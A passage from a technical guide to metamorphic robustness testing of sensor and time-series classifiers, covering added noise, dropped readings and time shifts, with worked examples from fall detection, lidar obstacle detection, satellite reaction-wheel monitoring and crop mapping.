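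A fixed signal-to-noise ratio can also add unrealistic amounts of noise to some windows. If a sitting window has an RMS of 0.1 m/s², 20 dB means noise of 0.01 m/s², a twentieth of the noise added to a walking window. Electronic noise does not depend on what the wearer is doing, so it is better to take σ from the sensor's data sheet and report the resulting ratio for each class. With σ = 0.02 m/s², the ratio is 40 dB for walking and 14 dB for sitting.

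Two disturbances with the same signal-to-noise ratio can have very different shapes. A single spike of 10 m/s² in 128 readings has an RMS of 0.88 m/s², which gives a ratio of about 7 dB for the walking window. Gaussian noise at 7 dB changes every reading, typically by 0.88 m/s², while the spike changes only one and could be mistaken for the impact of a fall. The tester should therefore set the height, length and number of spikes directly.

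Windmann, Wittenberg and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Sensor-Fault Robustness in Forecasting*, set fault magnitudes for testing models that predict future sensor readings. At full severity, Gaussian noise is as large as the signal's standard deviation, a spike is 7.5 standard deviations high, drift reaches 0.75 standard deviations, and loss of gain cuts the amplitude to a quarter. They chose these strong limits to make data sets comparable, not to match how often or how badly sensors fail. These magnitudes may lie above the must-hold zone for a classifier.

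### Adding noise before filtering and scaling

Electronic noise arises in the sensor, but most classifiers receive processed readings. Suppose the wrist software smooths the record by averaging each reading with its four nearest neighbours. Independent errors partly cancel, so noise of 0.2 m/s² shrinks by a factor of √5 to 0.089 m/s². A tester who adds noise of 0.2 m/s² after the smoothing gives the model more than twice the noise it would receive in use.

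Scaling can remove a disturbance completely. For example, dividing each window by its standard deviation cancels a 5% change of gain in the raw record. If the tester applies the same change after the division, it reaches the model in full, and any failure it causes could not happen on the device. The tester should therefore change the raw record, apply the sensor's own limits, such as its largest possible reading, and then run all the usual processing.

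*DeepArrhythmia* (2026) follows this order for a system that classifies heartbeats in electrocardiograms. It adds noise to 10-second segments, then recomputes the images and measurements that the system uses. Without noise, the system classified 84.8% of 5,374 beats correctly. At 6 dB, Gaussian noise lowered this to 82.0%, but slow drift lowered it only to 84.3%, because a filter removes most drift before classification.

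The researchers kept the detected heartbeat positions at their noise-free values, so this test leaves out the errors that noise can cause by disrupting heartbeat detection. In a separate test, they moved detected peaks by 6 to 30 samples, which lowered the F1 score by 0.256 for beats that start in the upper part of the heart. The F1 score combines missed beats and false alarms on a scale from 0 to 1.

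Some classifiers use summary features, such as a window's average or the number of times the signal crosses zero. *Feature Anchors for Time-Series Sensor-Based Human Activity Recognition* (2026) shows that some families of features remain fairly stable under Gaussian noise while others change sharply. Noise of 0.2 m/s² shifts the average of 128 readings by only about 0.02 m/s², but it can add dozens of zero crossings to a recording with almost no movement. Adding the same amount of noise to each computed feature would miss this difference.

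### The noise pattern and driverless cars

Wu, Sun and Zhou (2019), in *The impact of a dot*, proposed "noise" as a metamorphic relation pattern, a special case of the symmetry pattern. They applied it to obstacle detection, machine translation and software that finds names in text.

In 2018, testers used such a relation on Apollo, Baidu's driving software. Apollo receives a cloud of points from a lidar, a sensor that measures distances with laser pulses. It uses a map to discard points outside the region of interest (the road and its junctions), and a neural network then detects obstacles among the remaining points. The relation required that adding a few points outside this region not stop Apollo from detecting an obstacle inside it.

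The testers scattered random points outside the region in recorded frames, using three different numbers of points and 1,000 frames for each. A frame normally contained more than 100,000 points.

| Points added | Frames with fewer obstacles than before | Violation rate |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 27 of 1,000 | 2.7% |
| 100 | 121 of 1,000 | 12.1% |
| 1,000 | 335 of 1,000 | 33.5% |

In one frame, adding ten points was enough to make the system miss a pedestrian. Baidu confirmed the problem and suggested training the network on altered data. But if the filter had worked as Baidu's documentation described, the network would have received the same points as before, so the failures suggest a software defect as well as a fragile model. Adding noise only after the filter would not have revealed these failures.

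The rates are hard to interpret as numbers of missed obstacles. The testers compared only how many obstacles Apollo reported, so a lost pedestrian would go unnoticed if a false obstacle appeared in the same frame. They also used no labels, so some obstacles that disappeared may have been false detections. They left out Apollo's tracking stage, which follows obstacles from frame to frame and might have compensated for some losses.

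Later work makes the scattered points more plausible. *Detecting the Anomalies in LiDAR Pointcloud* (2023) describes a real lidar with defective shielding that produced many scattered false points as it passed a mobile phone mast. Most of those points had low intensity, whereas the Apollo testers drew intensities at random from the whole range in the frame. A test that used mostly low-intensity points would be more realistic.

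*Evaluating the Robustness of LiDAR-based 3D Obstacles Detection* (2024) moved existing points instead of adding new ones. Random shifts of less than 2 cm changed the number of detected obstacles by up to 17.5%, and larger, more targeted shifts changed it by up to 23.5%. The study tested four research models as well as Apollo's, so the weakness is not limited to one company's filter.

### Independent and correlated noise

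Independent noise is the easiest kind to generate and often the easiest to withstand, because errors in neighbouring readings tend to cancel. In correlated noise, a reading that is too high is usually followed by another that is too high. A common model is:

*n*ₜ = *ρn*ₜ₋₁ + *e*ₜ

Here *n*ₜ is the noise at step *t*, *e*ₜ is a fresh Gaussian error with standard deviation σ, and *ρ* is the correlation between neighbouring errors. The noise has an RMS of σ/√(1 − *ρ*²), so for 0.2 m/s² with *ρ* = 0.5 the tester sets σ to 0.173 m/s². The five-reading average shows why correlation matters even when the power is equal:

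| Noise of 0.2 m/s² in the raw record | Left after smoothing |
|---|---|
| Independent | 0.089 m/s² |
| Correlated, *ρ* = 0.5 | 0.133 m/s² |
| Correlated, *ρ* = 0.9 | 0.185 m/s² |
| Constant offset | 0.200 m/s² |

The order can reverse with different processing. For software that subtracts each window's mean, a constant offset is the easiest disturbance of all.

*ARTA* (Hojjati and Armanfard, 2026) used this model with *ρ* = 0.5 to test programs that detect anomalies in time series. Correlated noise at 30 to 10 dB harmed the programs far more than replacing 1% to 20% of the values with extreme ones, but the two kinds of noise were on different scales, so they were not compared at equal power. The paper also likens its correlated noise to the drift of an ageing sensor. With *ρ* = 0.5, however, the correlation falls to 0.1% after ten readings, which is a fifth of a second on the wrist sensor.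 Imitating slow drift requires a *ρ* very close to 1, or a ramp.

Even correlated noise leaves out much of what happens to a worn sensor. *Peak-Detector* (2026) adds Gaussian noise to test a program that finds heartbeats, but states that such testing does not replace tests in daily life, where the wearer moves and the sensor slips. Recordings of these disturbances, made while the wearer's true activity is known, are a better basis for a relation.

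Errors can also combine. *Stability of Differential Stochastic Variational Inequalities with History-Dependent Responses and Transfer Learning* (2026) tested a model that predicts a person's state of health and was 97.3% accurate without noise. The model was fairly robust to each of several kinds of noise alone but more sensitive to a mixture of them. The test covered only one person over ten days.

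### Noise tests on a satellite component

*Formal Verification of Local Robustness of a Classification Algorithm*, by researchers at the aerospace company Thales and KTH Royal Institute of Technology, gives a detailed example of noise relations for time series. The program it describes monitors reaction wheels, the motor-driven discs that turn a satellite. It must use records of a wheel's speed and friction to decide whether the wheel is normal or has one of four anomalies, A to D, each with three levels of urgency.

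The program has three stages:

1. It divides the record wherever the friction jumps and estimates the friction in each part.
2. It summarizes the sizes of the jumps in two histograms, one for anomaly C and one for D.
3. Two small neural networks, each with one hidden layer of ten neurons, assign the histograms to "no anomaly" or one of the three urgency levels. Simple thresholds detect anomalies A and B.

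On validation data, the program detected 99.6% of the anomalies, and 97.1% of its alarms were correct. The robustness tests covered only the two networks.

The researchers varied the strength of each kind of change the domain experts had chosen, starting at 0.1%. They stopped at an SNR of 20 dB for changes of gain and 35 dB for noise and drift, because the classifier always failed on stronger changes. At 35 dB the noise is only 1.8% of the signal, which would be 0.036 m/s² for the walking window. For missing data, they removed 0.1% to 50% of the readings. These changes have no SNR here because the removed values leave nothing to compare.

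| Change | Effect on the networks |
|---|---|
| Uniform noise | The best tolerated of the three random noises at a similar SNR |
| Gaussian noise | More failures than uniform noise, including missed anomalies |
| Poisson noise | The most failures; at high strength, up to 100% of anomalies missed |
| Linear drift | Little change |
| Missing data | No radical change for most classes |
| Change of gain | Many changed classes above 2% |

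The researchers made the Poisson noise by adding random values from a Poisson distribution with an average of 1, scaled to the chosen strength. Half the power of this noise is a constant offset, and unlike the noise in a real count, its size doesn't depend on the current reading. Speed and friction also aren't counts, so the Poisson result is weak evidence of how the networks would cope with noise on a satellite.

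The sensitivity to gain may be partly unavoidable. The histograms record the size of the friction jumps, and larger jumps generally mean a more urgent case of anomaly C. A sensor that reads 2% too high may give an unchanged wheel the same record as a wheel with 2% more friction, and no classifier could tell the two apart from that record alone. When the researchers counted only whether the network still detected the anomaly, whatever its urgency, the results improved for every kind of change. The remaining errors under changed gain were more often missed anomalies than false alarms.

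### Sampling compared with formal verification

The simplest way to test a noise relation is to run the program on many copies of a record, each with different random noise. Each failure gives an engineer a specific noisy record to examine. If 300 copies produce no failures, that supports an upper limit of 1% on the failure rate, but failures are still possible.

Formal verification uses mathematical proof to cover every input in a stated set, including untested ones. The reaction-wheel study used Marabou, a program that takes a neural network and a range for each input. For networks this small, Marabou either proves that no combination of inputs within those ranges changes the class or returns one that does.

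Marabou could not analyse the Python code that turns a record into histograms, so the researchers combined the two approaches:

1. They applied a change to a correctly classified record ten times. For random noise these were ten draws, and for drift and gain they varied the strength.
2. They ran the normal processing on all ten versions and obtained ten histograms.
3. For each bar of the histogram, they noted the lowest and highest value. These ranges form an envelope.
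4. They asked Marabou whether any histogram inside the envelope belonged to one of the three other classes.

A record counted as robust only if the network assigned the same class to every histogram in its envelope. In one example, Gaussian noise at 0.5% of the signal's amplitude produced an envelope around a record of anomaly C at the lowest urgency level. Marabou found a histogram in that envelope that the network assigned to the middle urgency level.

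A proof of this kind covers only histograms inside the envelope, and some noisy records can fall outside it. If a bar's height varies continuously, an eleventh random draw has a 2 in 11 chance, or 18%, of falling outside the range of the first ten. The gaps may be small, because going from 10 to 100 repetitions widened the envelope by only about 2%, while taking nine times as much computation. The envelope also contains histograms that no noisy record could produce, since it allows every bar to take its extreme value at once. A counterexample from Marabou may therefore be impossible in practice, and confirming it would require finding a real noisy record that produces it.

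The same problem would arise on the wrist sensor without any histograms. Suppose a verifier allows an error of up to 0.2 m/s² in each of the 384 readings. The worst case might need every error to have the right sign, and random noise has less than one chance in 10¹¹⁵ of producing that pattern. A failed proof would then show that a harmful input exists, but not that electronic noise would ever produce it. Gaussian noise also has no upper limit, so any proof has to leave out its largest errors.

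The researchers also obtained proofs that don't depend on sampled noise. For anomaly C at the lowest urgency, they took the range of each bar's height over all correctly classified records and calculated a sum of the heights, each weighted in proportion to the bar's position. Using Marabou, they proved that the network gives the right class to every histogram within these ranges whose weighted sum is between 1.32 and 1.83. The condition excluded 30 of the known records in this class, or 11%. They found similar conditions for the highest urgency and for "no anomaly C", but none for the middle level or for any class of anomaly D.

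For most classifiers, running sampled inputs through the complete program is the better first test, because it covers the processing and needs no special tools. Verification is worth adding when the network is small and rare failures would be serious.

### When noise must change the answer

Sometimes noise is one of the classes. *Learning a quantitative criterion for distinguishing chaos from noise* (2026) presents a classifier that separates random series from chaotic ones, which look random but follow a fixed rule. The researchers gradually mixed Gaussian noise into chaotic series until only noise was left. The classifier kept its original answer over a range of noise levels and then changed to "noise", as it should. A monitor that reports faulty sensors also needs a must-change relation, because strong noise is one of the faults it has to detect.

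Replacing readings with noise, instead of adding noise to them, makes the end point easy to calculate. Chuah, Kruger and colleagues (2022), in *Framework for Testing Robustness of Machine Learning-Based Classifiers*, did this with blood measurements from 159 children, 83 of them with autism. Six classifiers each used measurements of five substances in the blood to identify the children with autism. The researchers replaced a growing share of the values for each substance with random values that had the same average and spread, repeating this 1,000 times at each level. Average accuracy fell in a nearly straight line, from 91.7–95.8% with no replacement to 50.3–50.6% with complete replacement.

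The final 50% follows from the balance of the classes. If half the children have autism and the inputs are pure noise, the classifier's answer has no connection with the truth. It is then right half the time, whichever answer it prefers. If noise replaced a share *p* of the children's complete records, and *A*₀ were the accuracy on intact records, the expected accuracy would be:

*A*(*p*) = (1 − *p*)*A*₀ + *p*/2

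This is a straight line that starts at 93.8% and falls 4.4 percentage points for every 10% of records replaced, close to the 4 points that Chuah and colleagues report. It reaches 80%, which they describe as a common minimum for clinical use, when just under a third of the records are noise.

Chuah and colleagues, however, replaced individual values, so the formula is only an approximation. With 10% of the values replaced, 0.9⁵, or 59%, of the children keep all five of their original values. The nearly straight line is therefore an empirical finding, but any classifier would reach the same end point. The end point can be quite different in unbalanced data. If only 2% of windows show a fall, a detector that always outputs "no fall" is 98% accurate even on pure noise.

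Because the end point is fixed, replacement noise barely distinguished the six classifiers. Added Gaussian noise distinguished them better. When it was as large as the natural spread of each measurement, the random forest's accuracy fell from 91.7% to 84.7%, while logistic regression's fell only from 95.8% to 95.4%. Chuah and colleagues used this noise to represent systematic errors, such as drift between batches of samples. But they drew a separate error for each value, whereas a real batch error shifts many samples together.

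They also added the noise to the training and test data and retrained the classifiers each time. Because the classifiers could adapt to the noise, these results don't show how a model trained on clean measurements would respond to it.

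## How are relations for dropped data built?

A relation for dropped data requires the predicted class to stay the same when some readings never reach the classifier. Most classifiers need an input of fixed length, so other software has to fill or close the gaps before the model runs, and the test covers that software too. To specify the test, an engineer has to say which readings disappear and what the model receives in their place.

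### Four kinds of loss

Scattered loss removes single readings. Burst loss removes consecutive readings, often because a lost radio packet carried several of them or something briefly blocked the signal. A channel stops sending data when one axis of the sensor fails, and a whole device stops when its battery runs out. Sometimes all the readings arrive, but in the wrong order, because some network protocols do not put packets back in sequence.

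Worn sensors seem to lose readings most often in short bursts. In *A multi-level annotated sensor dataset of gait freezing manifestations and severity*, Borzì, Demrozi and colleagues (2026) recorded 22 people with Parkinson's disease wearing four Bluetooth sensors. The wrist accelerometer lost 3.1% of its readings. Most losses on the four sensors were bursts of less than 0.1 seconds (6 readings at 60 per second), but a few gaps lasted several seconds or a whole session. In *Feasibility Study of a Wearable System*, the most common burst length was 0.064 seconds, and the longest burst came while the sensors were still connecting.

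The amount of loss varies widely between devices, so a tester can't take the amount to drop from another device's logs. The wrist sensor in *A database of human gait performance on irregular and uneven surfaces* lost only 0.13% of its readings. In windows of 128 samples, that averages one lost sample in every six windows, whereas a loss of 3.1% averages four per window.

### What the classifier receives

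Suppose one axis reads 1.0, 1.2, 1.6, 1.4 and 1.1 g, and the radio loses the third reading:

| Treatment of the gap | What the model receives | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Insert zero | 1.0, 1.2, 0, 1.4, 1.1 | Zero is also a possible reading |
| Repeat the last value | 1.0, 1.2, 1.2, 1.4, 1.1 | A long gap looks like a motionless wearer |
| Draw a straight line | 1.0, 1.2, 1.3, 1.4, 1.1 | The line cuts off peaks |
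| Add a mask | Filled readings, plus 1, 1, 0, 1, 1 | The model needs masks in its training data |
| Close the gap | 1.0, 1.2, 1.4, 1.1 | Later readings move forward |

Zeros are a poor way to fill gaps in accelerometer data because an accelerometer reads zero on every axis in free fall. Filling a gap of 13 samples with zeros imitates 0.26 seconds of free fall, or a drop of about 33 cm, so a fall detector that raises an alarm is responding reasonably to its input.

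Closing the gaps left by dropped readings distorts the signal's timing. If 13 scattered readings out of 141 disappear, the remaining 128 fill a window but cover 2.82 seconds instead of 2.56, so the wearer seems to walk 10% faster.

Many programs rescale each axis so that its average is zero, so a zero inserted for a missing reading looks like an average reading. To distinguish the two, Fan, Jindal and Atapour-Abarghouei (2026), in *Missingness-Conditioned Spatio-Temporal Fusion for Human Activity Recognition from Low-Quality Wearable Sensor Data*, gave their network a mask, a second series that marks each reading as present or missing. When scattered readings were missing, removing the mask barely changed the macro-F1 (the F1 score averaged over all classes), from 93.4% to 93.0%. When all the channels of one sensor type at one place on the body were missing, removing the mask lowered the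 score from 91.6% to 83.2%.

Recent studies fill gaps in different ways. *Source-Learned Reliance for Selective Test-Time Adaptation of Multimodal Time Series* (2026) inserts zeros because the models it tests take zeros in place of missing values. *Breaking feature collapse in self-supervised time series encoders* (2026) uses the average of the channel's remaining readings. The two papers' results are not comparable even at the same loss rate.

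When a test fails, the engineer can check whether the filling method caused the failure by removing the same readings again and filling the gap differently. If the classifier labels a walking window "fall" when the gap is filled with zeros but "walking" when it is filled with a straight line, changing the filling code is probably the simplest fix. If the test fails with every reasonable filling method, the model probably depends too heavily on the lost readings.

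The imputation method that restores lost values most accurately may not be the best choice for classification. On 85 data sets, *Label-Guided Imputation via Forest-Based Proximities for Improved Time Series Classification* (2025) found that the method that restored values most accurately on average was not among those that gave a random forest its best classifications.

Filling can also hide gaps from the tester. The Opportunity data set of daily activities has many real gaps, which researchers usually fill beforehand by linear interpolation. When Fan and colleagues kept the gaps and retrained their models, macro-F1 fell by 2.2 to 6.4 points. The wrist specification excludes source windows that already contain a gap, but a tester who starts from a filled data set can't identify those windows.

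### Seven algorithms with dropped and swapped samples

An early systematic comparison by Benedick, Robert and Le Traon (2021), *A Systematic Approach for Evaluating Artificial Intelligence Models in Industrial Settings*, shows how much filling in dropped data can help. They trained six neural networks and WEASEL, an algorithm that classifies a series by the short patterns in it, on 20 public sets of sensor data. They tested robustness only on models with more than 90% accuracy. This requirement eliminated one network and seven data sets, leaving 53 models.

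Benedick and colleagues dropped between 1% and 20% of the samples at random and replaced each one with the average of its two neighbours. In a separate test, they swapped up to 20% of the samples with others up to ten positions away. A model counted as affected if its accuracy fell by more than 1%. The results tables list 52 of the 53 models:

| Algorithm | Data sets | Affected by swapping | Affected by dropping |
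|---|---|---|---|
| MLP | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| MCDCNN | 5 | 3 | 0 |
| CNN | 7 | 4 | 0 |
| WEASEL | 11 | 9 | 1 |
| FCN | 12 | 12 | 3 |
| ResNet | 13 | 13 | 1 |
| All | 52 | 43 | 5 |

In the harshest swapping test, MLP, MCDCNN and CNN lost 3% to 5% of their accuracy on average, while ResNet and FCN lost about 30%. These averages cover different data sets, because each includes only those on which the algorithm had exceeded 90% accuracy. Of the four data sets common to all six algorithms, swapping still affected ResNet and FCN on all four and MLP on only two.

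Dropping data did little harm, except to WEASEL on the FordA recordings, where accuracy fell by 21% to 41%. Benedick and colleagues attribute the generally small effect to filling in the dropped values. The paper describes each filled value as an average, but its formula has a minus sign where an average needs a plus. For neighbours of 1.2 and 1.4, the formula gives 0.1 instead of 1.3. The generally small effect suggests that the code was correct, but a similar error in code could make a sound model fail the test.

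The researchers then tried to predict which models the changes would affect, because accurate predictions would have made most of the testing unnecessary. For each algorithm, they trained a decision tree on the settings of the change and on properties of the data, such as the length of the series, the number of classes and the similarity of series within a class. They checked the trees on new data from a model factory, where a light sensor distinguished blue, white and red parts.

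For swapping, the tree was right 89% of the time for WEASEL but 12% to 43% of the time for the neural networks. Guessing would be right about half the time. The trees did worse than guessing on the neural networks because the ranking had reversed, and MLP, MCDCNN and CNN were now the most fragile. The trees for dropping were right 80% to 100% of the time, but these predictions were easy because dropping rarely had an effect. Three of these trees had a single branch and always gave the same answer.

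Swapped samples often point to a fault in the receiving software, because a receiver can sort the readings if the sensor numbers or timestamps them. If the receiver can't sort them, a must-hold relation needs to limit both how many samples move and how far they move.

### The same loss rate in different patterns

Benedick and colleagues tested only scattered loss. Zhao, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *The Effect of Missingness-Pattern Mismatch on Method Selection for Time-Series Classification*, compared scattered loss with loss in bursts on 64 public data sets. They trained three classifiers on complete series, then removed 5% to 30% of the readings from the test series, either at random points or in one block. They removed the same number of readings either way and filled the gaps with straight lines.

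The best of the three classifiers for each test averaged 81.5% balanced accuracy, which gives every class equal weight, when the missing values were scattered and 70.4% when they formed a block. Accuracy was lower with the block on 62 of the 64 data sets. A claim that a classifier is robust to 10% missing data is therefore incomplete unless it states whether the missing values were scattered or in a block.

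The pattern of loss also matters when engineers choose between classifiers. Comparing the candidates on block loss when the device would have scattered loss lowered balanced accuracy by an average of 1.8 percentage points. The drop was 4.2 points at a loss rate of 30%, but there was no measurable difference at 5%. Comparing them on scattered loss when the device would have block loss lowered it by 0.4 points, which could be due to chance.

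Bursts do less harm when other channels continue. Opportunity has 113 channels from sensors all over the body. In Fan and colleagues' tests, a standard neural network called a Transformer lost these amounts of macro-F1:

| Loss in Opportunity | Drop in macro-F1, points |
|---|---|
| Scattered readings | 1.6 |
| Bursts | 2.2 |
| Single axes silent | 8.3 |
| One type of sensor silent at some places | 7.4 |
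| Whole devices silent | 5.6 |

The training data already included simulated faults of these kinds, so a model trained without them would probably do worse. When a classifier uses several devices, losing one can have little effect. In *Sensor-Specific Transformer (PatchTST) Ensembles with Test-Matched Augmentation* (2025), each device has its own models and the program combines their predictions, so losing any one device lowered the score by less than 0.9 points. A classifier that uses a single wrist sensor has no other device to fall back on.

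### Thirteen lost samples on the wrist

Losing about 10% of a wrist window means losing 13 of its 128 samples. Suppose the software now fills gaps with straight lines. For a regular movement that repeats *f* times a second, the largest error in a filled value, as a share of the movement's amplitude, is:

error = 1 − cos(2π*fd*)

Here *d* is the time from the lost sample to the nearest received sample on each side, when the two are equally far away. For a movement that repeats twice a second, such as the jolt of each step, a single lost sample has *d* = 0.02 seconds and an error of at most 3%. In the middle of a 13-sample burst, *d* is 0.14 seconds and the error can reach 119%, so the line may be low where the real movement was high.

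A fall is different because the evidence is concentrated in a few samples. In the earlier example the impact occupies samples 62 to 64. These are the chances of losing it when 13 samples disappear at random positions:

| | Scattered samples | One burst |
|---|---|---|
| The whole impact disappears | 0.08% | 9.5% |
| At least one of its three samples disappears | 28% | 13% |

Scattered loss almost never erases the impact but often damages it. If the three samples read 2, 4 and 2 g and the radio loses the middle one, the filled value is 2 g and the peak is only half as high. Fall windows therefore need a prerequisite even in the scattered test:

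| Change | Source inputs that count | Requirement |
|---|---|---|
| 13 scattered samples | Correctly classified walking and sitting windows; falls whose highest reading survives | Same class |
| One burst of 13 samples | Correctly classified walking and sitting windows; falls whose whole impact survives | Same class |
| One burst over the impact of a fall | Correctly classified falls | No must-hold relation |

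Experts still have to confirm the first two relations by labelling changed windows blind. A burst of 0.26 seconds is longer than most that Borzì and colleagues saw, so it may already be above the range where the relation must hold.

When the impact is among the dropped data, the right output depends on what remains. The window may still show a moment of free fall beforehand and a new resting position afterwards. If experts still recognize a fall from these, the must-hold relation can include such windows. Otherwise the best output is "unknown", because "sitting" would be a guess, and a dangerous one if someone is lying on the floor.

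The tester should also record how often this happens. If 1 in 100 fall windows contained a burst of 13 dropped samples at a random position, about 1 in 1,000 fall windows would lose the impact.

In *NT-FDS*, Waheed, Afzal and Mehmood (2021) tested a fall detector with up to 40% of the values missing at random. On the SisFall data set, they report that sensitivity fell from 100% with complete data to 81.8%. The paper seems to have counted daily activities as the positive class, since the test set had 44 falls and 33 daily activities, and 81.8% is 27 out of 33. The drop therefore may not mean that the detector missed almost a fifth of the falls.

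Together with the reported accuracies, this implies that the detector found 42 of the 44 falls with complete data and 41 with 40% of values missing, while false alarms rose from none to six. On a second data set, UP-Fall, it missed 23% of falls with 40% of values missing. The training data had the same share of missing values as the test data, so neither result shows how a model trained on complete records would perform on incomplete ones.

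### When the loss itself is evidence

All these tests delete readings without regard to what the wearer is doing. Statisticians call data missing completely at random when the chance of losing a value doesn't depend on any value, received or lost. Waheed and colleagues made this assumption but called it unreasonable.

It is sometimes acceptable to assume that data loss is unrelated to the wearer's activity. Borzì and colleagues found no systematic link between the two. But in *A dataset for complex activity recognition* (2020), smartwatches lost more data as their batteries ran down. If the wearers always did the activities in the same order, the later activities would have more gaps.

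A fall can also cause the loss, for example if the impact breaks a battery contact or the wearer lands on the sensor and blocks its signal. Suppose falls make up 0.1% of windows, and the sensor cuts out in 20% of falls but only 0.1% of other windows. By Bayes' rule, the probability of a fall when the sensor cuts out is:

(0.001 × 0.2) / (0.001 × 0.2 + 0.999 × 0.001) = 17%

The missing data raises the probability of a fall from 0.1% to 17%. A tester who deletes the last second of a walking window and requires the model to return "walking" prevents it from using this evidence. In the test record the wearer was still walking during that second, but in real use the same gap would often mean a fall.

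A directional relation is more suitable here, such as one stating that the "fall" score must not drop when the signal stops just after a jolt. The model can satisfy this relation only if it can distinguish missing readings from ordinary ones, which requires a mask or something similar. If the software fills the gap by repeating the last value, a broken sensor looks the same as a wearer keeping still.

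The engineer can decide which relation applies by comparing how often gaps occur in each class, using recordings where video or another independent source shows what happened. But a link between gaps and a class in the collected data may not exist elsewhere. For example, if the researchers recorded all the falls at the end of the day, when weak batteries were causing gaps, a model could learn to treat any gap as a fall.

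### Satellite series with missing dates

Clouds cause a similar problem for crop maps because they can hide a field for months. Wang, Belgiu and colleagues (2025), in *A Joint Learning Framework with Feature Reconstruction and Prediction*, studied series of up to 12 monthly images. The tasks included finding cropland in Hunan, China, and identifying crop types in western France and Catalonia. They trained an ordinary model on complete series, then removed images at random from the test series.

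They also trained a second model to cope with gaps. The ordinary model, which had seen only complete series, served as its teacher. The second model received the same series with 25% to 75% of the images removed, and its training rewarded three things: correct labels, class scores close to the teacher's, and internal features close to those the teacher computed from the complete series. The model thus learned to restore the features it needed for classification instead of the missing images themselves. These are the F1 scores in per cent, averaged over the classes for crop types:

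| Images removed | Cropland, ordinary model | Cropland, second model | Crop types, ordinary model | Crop types, second model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 80.7 | 82.1 | 84.8 | 84.0 |
| 25% | 79.7 | 81.8 | 82.1 | 83.2 |
| 50% | 77.2 | 81.3 | 72.1 | 80.5 |
| 75% | 67.5 | 79.4 | 48.5 | 70.7 |

Filling the gaps before classification usually made the results worse. Wang and colleagues tried five filling methods, from linear interpolation to neural networks, on three data sets with both simulated and real gaps. The ordinary model did better without filling in 29 of the 30 comparisons. Benedick and colleagues had found the opposite for sensor data, probably because neighbouring sensor readings are much more alike than images taken a month or more apart.

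Real gaps were harder than simulated ones in two of the three data sets. On the Sentinel-2 satellite images of Hunan, the source of the table's cropland figures, the ordinary model's F1 score was 77.3 with simulated gaps and 47.1 with real ones, while the second model scored 81.5 and 70.4. Wang and colleagues attribute the difference to real clouds, which tend to hide several months in a row. But the series with real gaps came from other, cloudier parts of the province, so regional differences may also have contributed. The PlanetScope satellites take images more often, so long gaps were rarer in their series of Hunan, and both models did slightly better with real gaps than with simulated ones (77.9 against 74.6 for the ordinary model, and 82.6 against 80.6 for the second).

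A simpler method, which removes random images during training without a teacher, raised the score on real gaps in the Sentinel-2 images of Hunan from 47.1 to 62.2, about two thirds of the full method's gain. But for crop types with real gaps, the simpler method lowered the score from 67.6 to 62.6, while the full method raised it to 70.2. The paper's headline figure for cropland, an average relative improvement of 6.9%, depends heavily on one case, since the four gains it averages are 2.5%, 2.9%, 4.3% and 18.0%.

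Classification worsened most for crops with a short season, for the same reason as for falls. Vegetables and melons usually grow for less than four months. If nine of twelve monthly images are removed at random, there is a 25% chance that none of the remaining three comes from a given four-month season. The ordinary model's F1 score for these crops fell from 66.2 with complete series to 15.1 with three quarters of the images removed, and the second model reached only 35.0. A must-hold relation for missing dates therefore needs the prerequisite that at least one image from the crop's growing season remains, and an expert may ask for more.

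## How are relations for time shifts built?

A time shift leaves the readings alone and changes when they occur. The term covers four different changes, and experts would expect something different in each case:

| Change | Example | Expected output | When the timing carries meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| The window moves over a longer recording | The wrist software starts a window 0.1 seconds earlier | Same class | The defining event leaves the window, or another activity enters it |
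| One channel's clock is off | A chest sensor lags 0.1 seconds behind the wrist sensor | Same class, within the usual synchronization error | The delay between channels helps to identify the class |
| The same event comes earlier or later in the day or season | Wheat ripens a week early | Same class, within normal variation | Two classes differ mainly in their timing |
| The same event runs faster or slower | The wearer walks 10% slower | Same class | Speed separates the classes, as with walking and running |

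*Learning with Category-Equivariant Architectures for Human Activity Recognition* (Maruyama, 2025) shifts all six channels of a phone's motion sensors by the same amount. This suits channels that share a clock, like the wrist sensor's three axes, but it doesn't test for an offset between the clocks of separate devices. Testing for that offset needs a separate relation, which shifts one device's channels relative to another's. The engineer can work out the largest offset from how fast the clocks drift apart and the time between synchronizations. Two clocks that differ by 50 parts per million, for example, drift 0.1 seconds apart in 33 minutes. The offset must also be too small to change which activity the data shows. Someone who takes two steps a second puts the left and right foot down half a second apart, so delaying one foot's sensor by half a second would make both feet seem to land together,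 as in a series of jumps.

None of the four changes reproduces the drift that occurs over months as sensors age or different people start to wear them. Altering existing data can't simulate this drift because nobody knows in advance what will change, so testing for it takes new labelled recordings.

### Cutting again, padding and wrapping round

Suppose a recording contains the readings 0.9, 1.0, 1.1, 1.3, 1.6 and 2.0 g, and the window holds the last five. To make its contents appear one sample later, the tester has to put something in the first position:

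| Method | Shifted window | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Cut again from the recording | 0.9, 1.0, 1.1, 1.3, 1.6 | Requires the longer recording |
| Pad with zero | 0, 1.0, 1.1, 1.3, 1.6 | Adds a moment of free fall |
| Pad with the first reading | 1.0, 1.0, 1.1, 1.3, 1.6 | Adds a moment without change |
| Wrap round | 2.0, 1.0, 1.1, 1.3, 1.6 | Adds a sudden drop of 1 g |

Only cutting the window again produces one that the device could have recorded. The other methods create artificial edges, so the edge, rather than the shift, may cause a change in class.

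Wrapping (a circular shift) can also put events in an impossible order. Suppose a wearer walks during samples 0 to 99, hits the ground at sample 100 and lies still until sample 127. After a circular shift of 28 samples, the window starts with the impact, followed by half a second of lying still, and then jumps straight to walking.

There is some evidence that these edges matter in training. In *Learning by Shifting*, Shamba, Bach and Taylor (2026) trained networks on unlabelled sensor data to give similar internal features to two shifted versions of the same record, then classified new records by their nearest labelled neighbour. Accuracy was 67.2% when the two versions were overlapping pieces of the record and 62.6% when they were circular shifts. Shamba and colleagues attribute the lower accuracy both to the artificial breaks and to very small circular shifts, which give the network almost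 nothing to learn.

Some data sets contain only pre-cut windows. If those windows overlap, the tester can often join neighbouring ones to recover the longer recording.

### Moving the wrist window

A shift of 5 samples is 0.1 seconds, and the original and shifted windows share 123 of their 128 readings. Let *S*ₖ(*x*) be the window cut again so that its contents appear *k* samples later, or earlier if *k* is negative. The must-hold relation is:

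*f*(*S*ₖ(*x*)) = *f*(*x*) for every *k* from −5 to 5

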